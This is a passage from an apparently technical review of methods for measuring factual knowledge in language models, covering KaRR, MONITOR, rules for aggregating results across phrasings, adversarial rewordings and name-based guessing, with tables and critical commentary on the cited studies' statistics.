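Dong and colleagues interpret KaRR causally, treating the naming of the relation as the treatment in an experiment. The average effect of a treatment is the outcome with it minus the outcome without it, so the effect here would be $P(o \mid s, r) - P(o \mid s)$. They write that subtraction and division differ only in the threshold each would need, but the examples contradict this. Naming the relation has a larger effect for the glassblower than for the politician by division (40 versus 6), but a smaller effect by subtraction (0.0195 versus 0.5). Because the two scores rank these facts in opposite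 orders, no choice of threshold can make them agree.

### Agreement with human judgment

To check KaRR against people's judgments, Dong and colleagues used GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with about 1.6 billion parameters. Three volunteers wrote about ten prompts for each of 410 facts from the relations in LAMA. They revised each prompt until the model's answers were of the right type. For example, GPT2-XL continued "The capital city of China is" with phrases such as "home to", but named cities when the prompt ended in "is called". Three other volunteers marked the answers as right or wrong, and each fact's human score was the average of its marks.

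Dong and colleagues used the same model to set the threshold. They chose 22 because, on a sample of 200 facts, it made the share that KaRR counts as known match the share that people considered known.

The table compares KaRR with four simpler methods. LAMA@1 checks whether the right object is the model's top answer to a single prompt, and LAMA@10 checks whether it is among the top ten. "Unknown facts found" is the share of facts with a human score below 0.5 that the method also counts as unknown.

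| Method | Kendall's tau | Unknown facts found | Standard deviation across templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA@1 | 0.17 | 83.3% | 1.37 |
| LAMA@10 | 0.08 | 65.8% | 2.27 |
| Consistent accuracy, with ParaRel | 0.22 | 69.2% | 0.94 |
| Average probability over several prompts | 0.32 | 78.0% | 2.34 |
| KaRR | 0.43 | 95.2% | 0.82 |

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs of facts that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.43 means KaRR and the human scores put about 72% of the pairs in the same order.

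The fairest comparison is with the average probability, at 0.32, because LAMA@1 and consistent accuracy only mark each fact as right or wrong and so can't rank two facts with the same mark. KaRR's lead over the average probability is smaller than its lead over those two methods, but it suggests that the baselines or the weights help. The human scores were also noisy, which limits how closely any method could match them. The volunteers who marked the answers had a kappa of 0.4, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

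The paper's p-value of 0.03 for KaRR's correlation also seems too high. It means that unrelated rankings would produce a correlation this strong about 3% of the time, but with 410 facts, a tau of 0.43 should have a p-value far below 0.001. Either the p-value is wrong or the correlation comes from far fewer data points.

The 95.2% covers only facts that people considered unknown, so it doesn't measure overall accuracy. A method that counted every fact as unknown would score 100%. In the test of false facts described below, KaRR counted 83% of the true facts as unknown, and a method that did so at random would find about 83% of the unknown ones. By that comparison, KaRR did better than chance by about 12 percentage points. Dong and colleagues don't report how often KaRR counted a fact as known when people did.

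For the last column, they scored 4,100 facts three times, with a different ParaRel template each time, and measured how much the overall score varied. (The paper gives 5.47 as the standard deviation for the average probability and 2.34 as its variance. These seem to be swapped, since 2.34 squared is about 5.47.) KaRR's overall score varied least. But an overall score can stay almost the same while the results for individual facts change, as Faghih and colleagues found with reworded questions.

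None of these tests shows whether KaRR detects when a model fails on an unusual name. The template test changed only the wording of the relation. The volunteers were told to write prompts from several angles, including some where the model must supply the subject, but the examples in their instructions call Obama only "Obama", "Barack Obama" and "President Obama". In one example, the model must fill in "Hawaii" after "President Obama was born in Honolulu", which comes close to giving away the answer.

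### False facts with common objects

A good score should reject false statements. To test this, Dong and colleagues removed the subject from ParaRel templates and recorded GPT2-XL's five most probable answers. For 14 relations, these answers included suitable objects, which were common but usually wrong. They then replaced the correct object in 100 facts from each of these relations with one of the common ones.

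The paper reports the share of false facts that each method accepted and the gap between this share and the share of true facts it accepted. Subtracting the gap gives the last column.

| Method | False facts accepted | True facts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA@1 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| LAMA@10 | 64.3% | 17.0% |
| Consistent accuracy, with ParaRel | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| Average probability over several prompts | 0.0% | 7.5% |
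| KaRR | 1.9% | 16.9% |

LAMA@1 accepted true and false facts equally often, so it gave no information about GPT2-XL's knowledge of these relations. KaRR accepted true facts at nearly nine times the rate of false ones. Averaging the probabilities was the only method that accepted no false facts, but it accepted fewer than half as many true ones as KaRR. Dong and colleagues had also matched the averaging threshold, 0.13, to human judgments. A lower threshold would have accepted more true and more false facts, so comparing the methods at one threshold each can't show which one separates true from false better.

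The test also favors KaRR, because the false objects are ones to which the model gives a high probability without a subject, and the subject ratio divides by that probability. LAMA@10 was bound to do badly, because the false objects came from the model's top five. A harder test would use wrong objects with a real connection to the subject, such as Vienna for the birthplace of Beethoven, who was born in Bonn but lived in Vienna for most of his life. Naming Beethoven makes Vienna more probable than it is for other people, and mentioning a birthplace makes any city more probable, so Vienna and Bonn could both pass.

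### The twenty models

Dong and colleagues applied KaRR to 20 models, none newer than 2023, so the scores are out of date. They sampled up to 20 facts from each of 600 relations, for a total of 10,691. The table includes half of the models, and its last two columns give the paper's scores for each ratio on its own.

| Model | Parameters | KaRR score | Subject ratio only | Relation ratio only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
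| GPT | 0.12 billion | 9.57 | 4.30 | 31.90 |
| GPT2-XL | 1.56 billion | 12.27 | 12.12 | 30.38 |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 7.97 | 10.44 | 23.73 |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 12.37 | 5.30 | 44.67 |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 13.86 | 6.02 | 45.36 |
| Alpaca | 13 billion | 8.24 | 3.77 | 31.50 |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 19.50 | 8.34 | 49.83 |
| WizardLM | 13 billion | 16.90 | 1.13 | 50.24 |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 14.56 | 6.98 | 44.80 |
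| OPT | 175 billion | 23.06 | 19.89 | 42.31 |

Within a model family, larger models scored higher. LLaMA gained only about two points from a ninefold increase in size. Dong and colleagues also compared three sizes of OPT, a family of models from Meta, and found that the larger ones did better on relations the smallest already partly knew and on a wider range of relations.

Alpaca and Vicuna were both made from LLaMA, but compared with LLaMA at the same size, Alpaca scored much lower and Vicuna much higher. Dong and colleagues suggest that training on instructions can make a model less reliable about facts, but that Vicuna benefited from training data produced by a more knowledgeable model. A simpler possibility is that further training changes how a model spreads probability over possible answers, which would change the ratios even if the model had neither gained nor lost any facts.

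Wu and colleagues found evidence for some of this when they used their lists of examples to test 49 open models on 20,000 facts. Larger models knew more, and training on instructions reduced the number of facts a tester could extract. Their test is better suited to comparing models because the models chose from lists of objects, so there was no threshold to transfer from one model to another.

KaRR comparisons between model families are harder to believe. GPT, with 0.12 billion parameters, scored higher than Falcon, which is nearly 60 times larger. GPT2-XL came within 0.1 points of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The threshold may be partly responsible, since Dong and colleagues chose it to match human judgments of GPT2-XL and then applied it to every model. A model that typically gives lower baseline probabilities will have higher ratios, so more facts will pass the same threshold. Making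 the scores comparable would require human judgments for each model.

The choice of facts adds to the problem because the threshold comes from LAMA's common relations, while most of the score comes from rarer ones. The 50 most common relations account for 90% of all facts in the source data, but the test includes at most 20 facts per relation, so these 50 supply no more than about 9% of the test. The accepted names also differ between models, because the researchers removed any object alias containing words outside a model's vocabulary.

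In all 20 models, the relation ratio gave a higher score than the subject ratio. The difference was largest for WizardLM, which scored 50.24 on the relation ratio and 1.13 on the subject ratio. If both columns use the threshold of 22, at least 15.8 of the 16.9 points in WizardLM's combined score came from facts whose subject ratio was 22 or lower. Some of those facts may still have had a substantial subject ratio, since a subject ratio of 10 and a relation ratio of 50 are enough to pass. Others may resemble the lawyer example, where the score came entirely from the type of answer. Publishing both ratios for each fact would distinguish these cases.

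### Changes that KaRR leaves out

KaRR varies names and templates, but its templates are all statements for the model to complete. Wang, Haddow and colleagues criticized KaRR in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge* (2023) for ignoring the form of the prompt and any misleading text before it. They also objected that the data weren't public, but Dong and colleagues have since released them.

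Both omissions can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues asked 12 models which country a place is in. The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna was right 35% of the time when it completed a statement and 73% when it answered a question. Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model trained on instructions, did better on statements (51%) than on questions (31%). A test that uses only statements will therefore favor some models over others for reasons other than knowledge.

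In another experiment, Vicuna's accuracy fell from 73% to 17% when the name of a wrong country came before the question, as in "England. Which country is the location of Cunter?" (Cunter is in Switzerland.) When the right country came first, accuracy rose to almost 100%.

Their own score, MONITOR, uses differences instead of ratios. It starts with the probability of the right answer when the prompt already contains that answer, and measures how far the probability falls under other prompts. For the effect of rewording on one fact with a single-token answer, the calculation is:

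$$D = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R} \big|\,P(o \mid s, r, i^+) - P(o \mid s, r_j)\,\big|$$

Here $i^+$ is the hint and $r_1, \dots, r_R$ are the different wordings. In one illustration, "Switzerland" has a probability of 0.4893 with the hint and 0.0145 under another prompt, a difference of 0.4748. MONITOR combines these differences with similar ones for misleading hints, then divides by the average probability with the right hint, and a lower score is better.

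MONITOR had a correlation of 0.846 with the models' average accuracy and took a third of the computing time of a full accuracy test. Part of that correlation may come from how MONITOR is calculated. If a model copies the hint, the starting probability is close to 1, so the difference is roughly 1 minus the ordinary answer probability. For such a model, MONITOR, unlike KaRR, would mostly measure how probable the right answer is.

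### Computing time and hidden probabilities

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that KaRR is slow to compute. With average numbers of names and templates, a fact has about eight phrasings. The calculation needs nine sets of phrasings: one for the tested subject and relation, one for each of four sampled subjects, and one for each of four sampled relations. Using every combination of name and template would take about 73 prompts per fact, compared with one in LAMA, and nearly 800,000 for the whole test. After each prompt, the model has to score each of the object's names.

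*Inside-Out* (2025) generates many candidate answers to each question, has a language model judge each one, and then scores them all in several ways. Like KaRR, this takes a lot of computing, so the study used only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

A bigger obstacle is that KaRR needs the probabilities of every answer and of the prompt's own text, which many companies don't provide for their models. *KScope* (2025) works without these probabilities. It generates several paraphrases of a question, samples answers that include step-by-step reasoning, and groups answers with the same meaning. It estimates each answer's probability from the frequency of its group, and allows for invalid responses such as refusals.

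Estimating KaRR from such frequencies would be impractical because the baselines are so small. In the glassblower example, $P(o \mid s)$ is 0.0005, so the right word would appear about once in 2,000 samples. Eight samples would almost certainly contain none, and computing the ratio would then mean dividing by zero.

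## Should a fact count as known in any phrasing, on average or in every phrasing?

KaRR takes a weighted average over phrasings, so a failure under a rare name barely lowers the score. A tester can instead weight every phrasing equally and choose how many failures to tolerate. This choice sets the aggregation rule, which combines the scores from many phrasings into one.

### Four rules and two models

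Let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be the probabilities that a model gives the right object under $n$ phrasings of a fact, with the object's names pooled. The usual rules are the maximum (any phrasing), the average, the share of phrasings that reach a threshold $\tau$, and the minimum (every phrasing):

$$\max_j p_j \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[p_j \ge \tau] \qquad \min_j p_j$$

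The bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If the tester has only grades, each $p_j$ is 0 or 1. The maximum then shows whether the model was ever right, and the minimum whether it was always right. Averaging that minimum over all facts gives consistent accuracy. (ParaEval's best-wording rule is also a maximum, but over wordings of the answer to one prompt.)

The table applies the rules to invented probabilities for "playwright" and its synonyms.

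| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| William Shakespeare worked as a | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| The occupation of William Shakespeare was | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Swan of Avon worked as a | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| The occupation of Swan of Avon was | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Share of phrasings at 0.5 or above | 50% | 75% |
| Share of phrasings at 0.8 or above | 50% | 0% |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.45 |

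Model A scores higher on the maximum and the average, and model B scores higher on the minimum. Under the threshold rule, B scores higher at a threshold of 0.5 and A at 0.8. Someone who always types Shakespeare's full name would do better with A, and someone who uses the nickname would do better with B.

The maximum also depends on what the tester chooses. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) chose the one instruction template that worked best for a whole task, and argued that this suits a developer who will put every user's input into a fixed template. They recommended the average for describing a model in general. The two scores can differ widely. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon and Vicuna, two small models of the time, tied for first among 16 models with a best-template score of 0.74, but their averages across templates were 0.17 and 0.15.

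Choosing the best phrasing separately for each fact gives a score at least as high as using one phrasing for all facts, and usually higher. But the tester needs the right answer to make that choice, so a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which phrasing to trust.

### Requiring a share of the phrasings

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models on a set of problems. One has a 50% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, and the other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both average 50%. Given enough attempts, the first model solves every problem at least once, while the second still solves only half. If a problem counts only when at least 80% of attempts succeed, the first model scores 0% and the second 50%.

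To show the whole pattern, they plot the share of problems with a success rate of at least $\tau$, for every $\tau$ from 0 to 1:

$$G(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of problems with } p_i \ge \tau}{\text{number of problems}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the success rate on problem $i$. For facts, $p_i$ would be the share of phrasings that the model answers correctly. The area under this curve equals the average success rate. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is also an average of the curve, but weighted by $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$, which is largest at low thresholds. With nine attempts, 87% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.2, so the any-phrasing rule is a very weak measure of a model's reliability.

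The ranking of real models can also change with the threshold. Dragoi and colleagues trained copies of one model with different methods and tested them on integration problems. At a threshold of 0.2, the copy trained with GRPO scored 66.0% and the copy trained with KL-Cov scored 62.0%. At 0.8, the KL-Cov copy led by 56.3% to 48.7%. The test used repeated attempts at identical problems rather than reworded questions about facts, but the same formulas apply to any set of attempts.

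For facts, a curve like this is more informative than any single rule. If a tester can report only one number, a high threshold such as 0.8 has an advantage over requiring success in every phrasing, because one faulty phrasing among ten can't by itself make a fact count as unknown.

### Three phrasings or thirty

The maximum and the minimum also depend on how many phrasings the tester tries. The table assumes that phrasings succeed independently of one another.

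| Number of phrasings | All succeed, if each has a 0.9 chance | At least one succeeds, if each has a 0.3 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 3 | 73% | 66% |
| 9 | 39% | 96% |
| 30 | 4% | Over 99.9% |

With nine phrasings, a fact that the model gets right 90% of the time would usually count as unknown under the every-phrasing rule, and a fact that it gets wrong 70% of the time would nearly always count as known under the any-phrasing rule. The expected average stays at 0.9 for the first fact and 0.3 for the second, however many phrasings are used. Scores under the any-phrasing and every-phrasing rules are therefore not comparable between tests with different numbers of phrasings.

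A model's results on different phrasings of a question are correlated, because a model that knows a fact well tends to answer correctly under most of them. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, on up to eight rewordings of each question in the SimpleQuestions set. When the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote the rewordings, Qwen3-8B answered 21.6% of them correctly. If it had an independent 21.6% chance on each rewording, it would get at least one of eight right for 86% of questions and all eight right for almost none. In fact, it got at least one right for 42.0% of questions and all of them right for 5.7%. Correlation therefore reduces the effect of adding phrasings but doesn't remove it.

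A tester can correct for the number of phrasings by estimating what a smaller set would have shown. Suppose a model is right under $c$ of $n$ phrasings. For a random set of $k$ of them, the chance of at least one right answer is:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) applies this formula to repeated attempts at a problem. The same reasoning gives $\binom{c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$ as the chance that all $k$ are right. For example, a famous subject might have 44 phrasings in KaRR's data and an obscure one six. If the model is right under 40 of the 44, the famous subject fails the every-phrasing rule, but six of its phrasings chosen at random would all succeed 54% of the time. Using 54% as the famous subject's score compares both subjects on six phrasings, but it doesn't make those phrasings equally difficult, because the famous subject's include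 several names and the obscure subject's only one.

### When one right answer is enough

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the any-phrasing rule to sort the errors a model makes on questions in their original wording. An error is recoverable (they call it a "semantic illusion") if some equivalent prompt produces the right answer. It is persistent (a "confabulation") if no prompt does and no response expresses doubt. They put an error in a separate class if no prompt produces the right answer but at least one response says that the model doesn't know.

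The test covered two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia and other factual questions. Each question had 30 rewordings, which were combined with three instructions to give only an answer and five settings for the randomness of the output. A second version of the test added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know". The table gives the results with ten rewordings per question.

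| Type of error | Without the invitation | With the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 62% | 64% |
| Persistent | 36% | 4% |
| Admitted doubt | 2% | 32% |

The invitation seems to turn nearly all persistent errors into honest doubt, but the honest doubt class also uses an any-phrasing rule. A single "I don't know" puts a question in that class, even if the model confidently gives wrong answers under all the other prompts.

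Labels based on about ten rewordings agreed well with labels based on all 30, with a kappa of around 0.8, so Kim and colleagues recommend using ten. But the ten came from the same 30, so agreement was bound to become perfect as the sample approached 30, and the result doesn't show how many labels another 300 rewordings would change. Among the persistent and recoverable errors, more rewordings could only move facts from persistent to recoverable, because a new rewording can't erase an earlier right answer. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the persistent share as an upper limit on the knowledge that prompting can't reach.

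"Recoverable" can also suggest more knowledge than the models showed. For the median recoverable question, Gemma answered correctly on 17% of the 30 rewordings (about five) and Llama on 13% (about four). At least half of these facts would fall well below a threshold of 0.5.

Some of the right answers may be lucky guesses. If a model doesn't know a fact but has a 5% chance of guessing it on each independent attempt, it has a 40% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts and a 79% chance in 30. Kim and colleagues' full set of rewordings, instructions and settings allows 450 attempts per question, and four of the five settings choose words partly at random.

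They checked whether the rewordings gave away the answer, and found that on average the rewordings hardly changed the right answer's probability. This makes hints an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't make luck unlikely. A right answer can also rank first because a wrong one becomes less probable, as happened in the DirectX example when "created by" replaced "developed by".

Luck probably doesn't explain the typical case. A success rate of 13–17% is high for an open question about a name or a date, so the model must at least have narrowed down the possible answers. Kim and colleagues also tested published methods for correcting errors, using only the original wording. Of the errors they flagged, methods based on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the recoverable ones but only 4% of the persistent ones. The classes therefore predict more than the results of the test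 that defines them, although a question with few plausible answers is easier both to guess and to correct.

A control would help separate knowledge from luck. The experimenter could choose a plausible wrong answer for each question and count how many of these wrong answers appear at least once in the same attempts. If they appear nearly as often as the right answers, most of the right answers are probably luck.

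### Searching for the wording that fails

Yu and colleagues instead start with questions that a model answers correctly and look for a rewording that makes it fail. They trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to write such rewordings in two stages. In the first, it earned a reward for keeping the meaning of a question and an additional one for differing from its other attempts. In the second, it earned more if the rewording made another copy of Qwen 2.5 3B answer incorrectly. A rewording earned nothing if DeepSeek-V3 judged that it changed the meaning.

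The table shows how many of the originally right answers became wrong after one rewording, and how many became wrong after at least one of five rewordings. PopQA is the set of Wikidata questions that Nishida and colleagues used in their pilot experiment.

| Model | SimpleQuestions, one rewording | SimpleQuestions, any of five | PopQA, one rewording | PopQA, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1% | 86.7% | 37.6% | 82.2% |
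| Qwen 2.5 32B | 34.6% | 71.2% | 38.1% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 51.4% | 46.3% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 50.3% | 49.8% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 8.3% | 17.6% |

GPT-5 was by far the most stable of the eight models in the study, though it is no longer among the leading models. It answered 54.9% of SimpleQuestions correctly in the original wording, but 26.0% of those answers failed under at least one rewording. It therefore answered about 41% of all questions correctly in both the original wording and all five rewordings meant to make it fail.

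These rewordings are harder to read than ordinary ones because the generator's instructions suggest double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, so the failures partly show how well a model can understand a difficult sentence. Training the generator also wasn't essential for finding them. When DeepSeek-V3 followed the same instructions without special training, at least one of its five rewordings made Qwen 2.5 7B fail on 84.5% of the TruthfulQA questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 85.8% for the trained generator. Some of the original answers may also have been lucky guesses, in which case a failure reflects missing knowledge rather than unstable knowledge.

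The results depend on the rewordings having the same meaning as the original. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% of single rewordings as equivalent, and two other language models accepted 84% and 86%. Graduate students who checked rewordings of 100 questions accepted 83%. These rates are similar, but the judges may not have accepted the same rewordings. If the students' rate held for the whole set, at least 4.5% of all rewordings would have passed DeepSeek-V3's check but failed the students'.

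An error rate of that size matters little for the other seven models, which failed on 42–55% of TruthfulQA questions after one rewording. But GPT-5 failed on only 6.2%, and altered questions could account for much of that figure, although the human sample is too small to give a precise estimate.

Faulty rewordings distort results more under the every-phrasing rule than under the others. Mizrahi and colleagues found that removing incorrect rewordings, which made up 10–16% of theirs, hardly changed how models ranked by maximum or average score. They didn't test the minimum, which corresponds to the every-phrasing rule. If 10% of rewordings are faulty, and the faults fall independently, about 65% of facts with ten rewordings will have at least one faulty rewording that could make a known fact count as unknown.

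### Why random rewordings give too high a minimum

The lowest score in a sample of phrasings is usually higher than the lowest score among all possible phrasings, and it can't be lower. If 2% of fair rewordings cause a wrong answer, a random sample of ten will miss all of them 82% of the time. Passing the test therefore shows only that the model answers correctly in the phrasings tested.

A standard list of difficult wordings wouldn't solve this, because the hardest wording of a request usually differs between models. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested seven older models on everyday requests, each worded eleven ways. Three Llama models all did worst on the same wording for only 2% of requests, compared with about 0.8% expected by chance. Llama 2 70B scored 29.2 out of 100 on average, but 54.9 when only the best wording of each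 request was counted and 9.4 when only the worst was. Some of that range may be noise in the scoring, because the highest and lowest of eleven noisy scores will differ even if wording has no effect.

Testing with near copies of a question is especially likely to miss the wording on which the model does worst. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) found that the worst rewording tends to be unusually far from the original in the model's internal representations. Yu and colleagues' results for factual questions fit this. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores on SimpleQuestions before and after they fine-tuned it on their generator's rewordings paired with the right answers. A different model wrote the test rewordings for each row, and Qwen3-8B's own were the closest to the originals.

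| Source of the test rewordings | Average | Right in every rewording | Right in any rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained generator | 21.2% → 26.4% | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6% → 26.3% | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.2% → 26.7% | 6.3% → 18.7% | 41.2% → 35.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.5% → 27.4% | 10.8% → 19.1% | 40.8% → 35.9% |

Before fine-tuning, near copies gave an every-phrasing score of 10.8%, almost twice the 5.7% from DeepSeek-V3's rewordings, although the averages differed by only three percentage points. Reports of an every-phrasing score should therefore state how many phrasings were used and who or what wrote them.

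Whether the fine-tuning helped also depends on the rule. Qwen3-8B improved greatly under the every-phrasing rule but got worse in all four rows under the any-phrasing rule. Yu and colleagues conclude that it became more consistent on questions it could already answer, rather than learning many new facts. The fall in the last column could mean that the model forgot some facts, or that it now repeats the same guess under every rewording and so has fewer chances to be right by luck.

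### Two rules in one study

Calderon and colleagues deliberately used both rules. They counted a fact as stored if the model succeeded at either of two tasks that included the opening of a Wikipedia article, and as known only if it succeeded on all four ordinary questions. They sampled eight answers for each task or question and counted it as a success if more than half of the gradable answers were right. They argue that reproducing a fact once is enough to show that the model has stored it, while recall shouldn't depend on how someone asks.

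Using different rules to decide whether a model has stored a fact and whether it knows the fact creates a gap by itself. If a model had an independent 80% chance of success on each of the six tasks, it would appear to have stored 96% of facts and to know 41%. In practice the tasks aren't independent, and an article's opening helps a model more than a bare question, so the gap that Calderon and colleagues found isn't necessarily an artifact of the rules. But its size depends partly on how many tasks and questions they used.

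Random sampling widens the gap further. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly each time, whatever the question. On a single question, it will get more than half of eight answers right 94% of the time, but it will do so on all four questions only 79% of the time. About a fifth of such facts would count as unknown because of sampling alone, and with nine questions about two fifths would. Testing too few phrasings makes the every-phrasing score too high, but taking too few samples per phrasing can make it too low, so adding phrasings alone doesn't ensure a more accurate result.

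### Measuring the spread

A tester can also measure how much the probabilities vary across phrasings. For the Shakespeare example, the standard deviation is 0.35 for model A and 0.05 for model B. But a model that gives "playwright" a probability of 0.01 under every phrasing has a standard deviation of zero, so a small standard deviation isn't evidence of knowledge.

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in MONITOR by measuring distances from a fixed point, $P^+$, the probability of the right answer when the prompt already contains it. With $D$ for the average distance under other wordings and $I$ for the average distance under misleading hints, the full score for one fact (lower is better) is:

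$$\mathrm{MONITOR} = \frac{1}{P^+}\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + I^2 + D \times I}{3}}$$

The result for a set of facts is the sum of the square roots divided by the sum of the $P^+$ values. If an answer has several tokens, the calculation averages the distances over them.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the question is what Haiti's official language is, and the accepted answer is "French", although Haitian Creole is also official. BLOOMZ-3B and Vicuna-7B both answered "French" to all three prompts, so they received the same grades.

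| | BLOOMZ-3B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with "French" before the question ($P^+$) | 0.761 | 0.928 |
| Probability with another wording | 0.527 | 0.849 |
| Probability with "Irish" before the question | 0.411 | 0.622 |
| MONITOR for these three prompts | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The difference between the models appears in the probabilities but not in the grades. It would also appear in the minimum probability, which is 0.411 for BLOOMZ and 0.622 for Vicuna.

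MONITOR measures spread, but it also depends on how a model responds to being given the answer. Wang and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA and a 13-billion-parameter WizardLM on 20 relations. WizardLM had the higher average accuracy (51.5% to 50.8%) and the higher minimum (33.1% to 30.5%), while LLaMA had the higher maximum (71.2% to 66.0%). LLaMA had the better MONITOR score (0.479 to 0.560, where lower is better). This may partly be because WizardLM gave the right answer a lower probability when the prompt contained it, which makes the score's denominator smaller. On questions about countries, putting the right answer first lowered WizardLM's accuracy from 86% to 56%. For that model, the probability it gives an answer it has been shown is a poor guide to how strongly it can express a fact.

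Wang and colleagues recommend using MONITOR to choose between models with similar accuracy, on the grounds that a lower score tends to mean more stable accuracy. Across 12 models, their figures for one relation, the languages a person speaks, imply a correlation of about 0.75 between MONITOR and the standard deviation of accuracy. There are large exceptions. OPT (2.7 billion parameters) and LLaMA (30 billion) had almost the same MONITOR score (0.536 and 0.543), but their accuracy had standard deviations of 12 and 34 percentage points. Testers interested in stability should therefore report the standard deviation itself, alongside average accuracy.

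## Does a high score show knowledge, and a low score its absence?

A model that gives the right answer in every phrasing may know the fact, or it may be making the same lucky guess each time. A model that fails in every phrasing may still have stored the fact. To find out how often scores are wrong in either way, a tester needs evidence of the model's knowledge other than the score.

### Guessing from the name

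Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, asked BERT-base for the native language of five French-speaking actors.

| Actor | BERT-base's answer |
|---|---|
| Jean Marais | French |
| Daniel Ceccaldi | Italian |
| Orane Demazis | Albanian |
| Sylvia Lopez | Spanish |
| Annick Alane | English |

The answers are plausible guesses based on the names alone, and one happens to be right. Rewording the question wouldn't expose the guess about Marais, because every rewording keeps his name. A model that relies on the name will answer "French" under any template, so the fact will pass even the every-phrasing rule. Taking more samples or raising the probability threshold won't help either if the model guesses confidently. An alias helps only if it suggests a different language, and many subjects have no alias.

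Poerner and colleagues made the smaller version of LAMA that Jiang and colleagues used by removing facts that are easy to guess. Their first filter removed every fact whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as the maker of the Fiat Multipla. This removed 12% of all the facts, but 81% of those about manufacturers. The second filter covered people's languages, nationalities and places of birth and death. They asked BERT which language, city or country a person's first name or surname is common in, and removed the fact if the right answer was among BERT's top three for either name. This filter removed 58% of the facts about native languages.

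| Model | All facts | After the first filter | After both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| BERT-large | 30.6% | 24.6% | 23.0% |
| BERT-base with the name replaced | 29.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |

Most of BERT-base's nine-point drop probably came from losing the clues in the names, rather than from the filters also removing the facts BERT knew best. The evidence is in the bottom row, where BERT receives a list of numbers computed from Wikipedia to represent the subject, in place of its name. This version can't use the spelling, and its score fell by less than one point, so the remaining facts don't seem much harder in themselves.

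Later models had the same weakness. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists several models trained with extra factual data, and all that had scores on both versions did worse on the filtered one. But the second filter covers only associations that BERT has. A larger model probably associates more names with places and languages, so a tester should rerun the filter with the model under test.

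Another control keeps the facts and chooses distractors that match the name. For Daniel Ceccaldi, Italian should be one of them. Preferring French to Italian is evidence that the model knows something about him, but preferring French to Finnish is not. This control doesn't work for Marais, because the best guess from his name is also the right answer, so the tester can compare subjects instead. Suppose a model gives "French" a probability of 0.90 for Marais, 0.85 for an invented person called Jean Maraud and 0.05 on average for people chosen at random. KaRR's subject ratio uses randomly chosen people, so it would be 18. With the invented namesake as the baseline, it would be 1.06, which shows that the name alone could account for nearly all of the probability. The model may still know the fact, but a fact it could have guessed from the name is a poor test item.

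### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The opposite mistake is to score a fact as unknown when the model has stored it. *Inside-Out* looks for such cases by defining knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Let $A$ be the set of right answers to question $q$, including different names for the same object, and $W$ the set of plausible wrong ones. With $S(q, a)$ for the score of answer $a$:

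$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}[S(q, a) > S(q, w)]$$

For a single phrasing $q$ of a question, $K_q$ is the share of pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right one scores higher. The knowledge score $K$ is the average of $K_q$ over all phrasings of the question. A strict version, $K^*$, is 1 if the model ranks every pair correctly in every phrasing, and 0 otherwise.

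The experiment used about 1,700 questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a book's author, a musician's record label and a product's manufacturer. The researchers chose relations with one clear answer but many possible candidates. A model can guess a capital from about 200 candidates, but a spouse could be almost anyone. For each question, they took 1,000 random samples from each of three models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B), plus the answer each model gave without random sampling. For 64% of the questions, these answers didn't include the reference answer from the database, so the researchers added it. Another language model marked every answer as right or wrong.

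They then ranked the answers in three ways. The first used the probability the model gave each answer, with and without a correction for length. The second was verification, in which they showed the model a proposed answer and measured the probability that it would call the answer correct. The third used a classifier, a small program trained on the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally as it reads the question and answer) to predict whether an answer is right.

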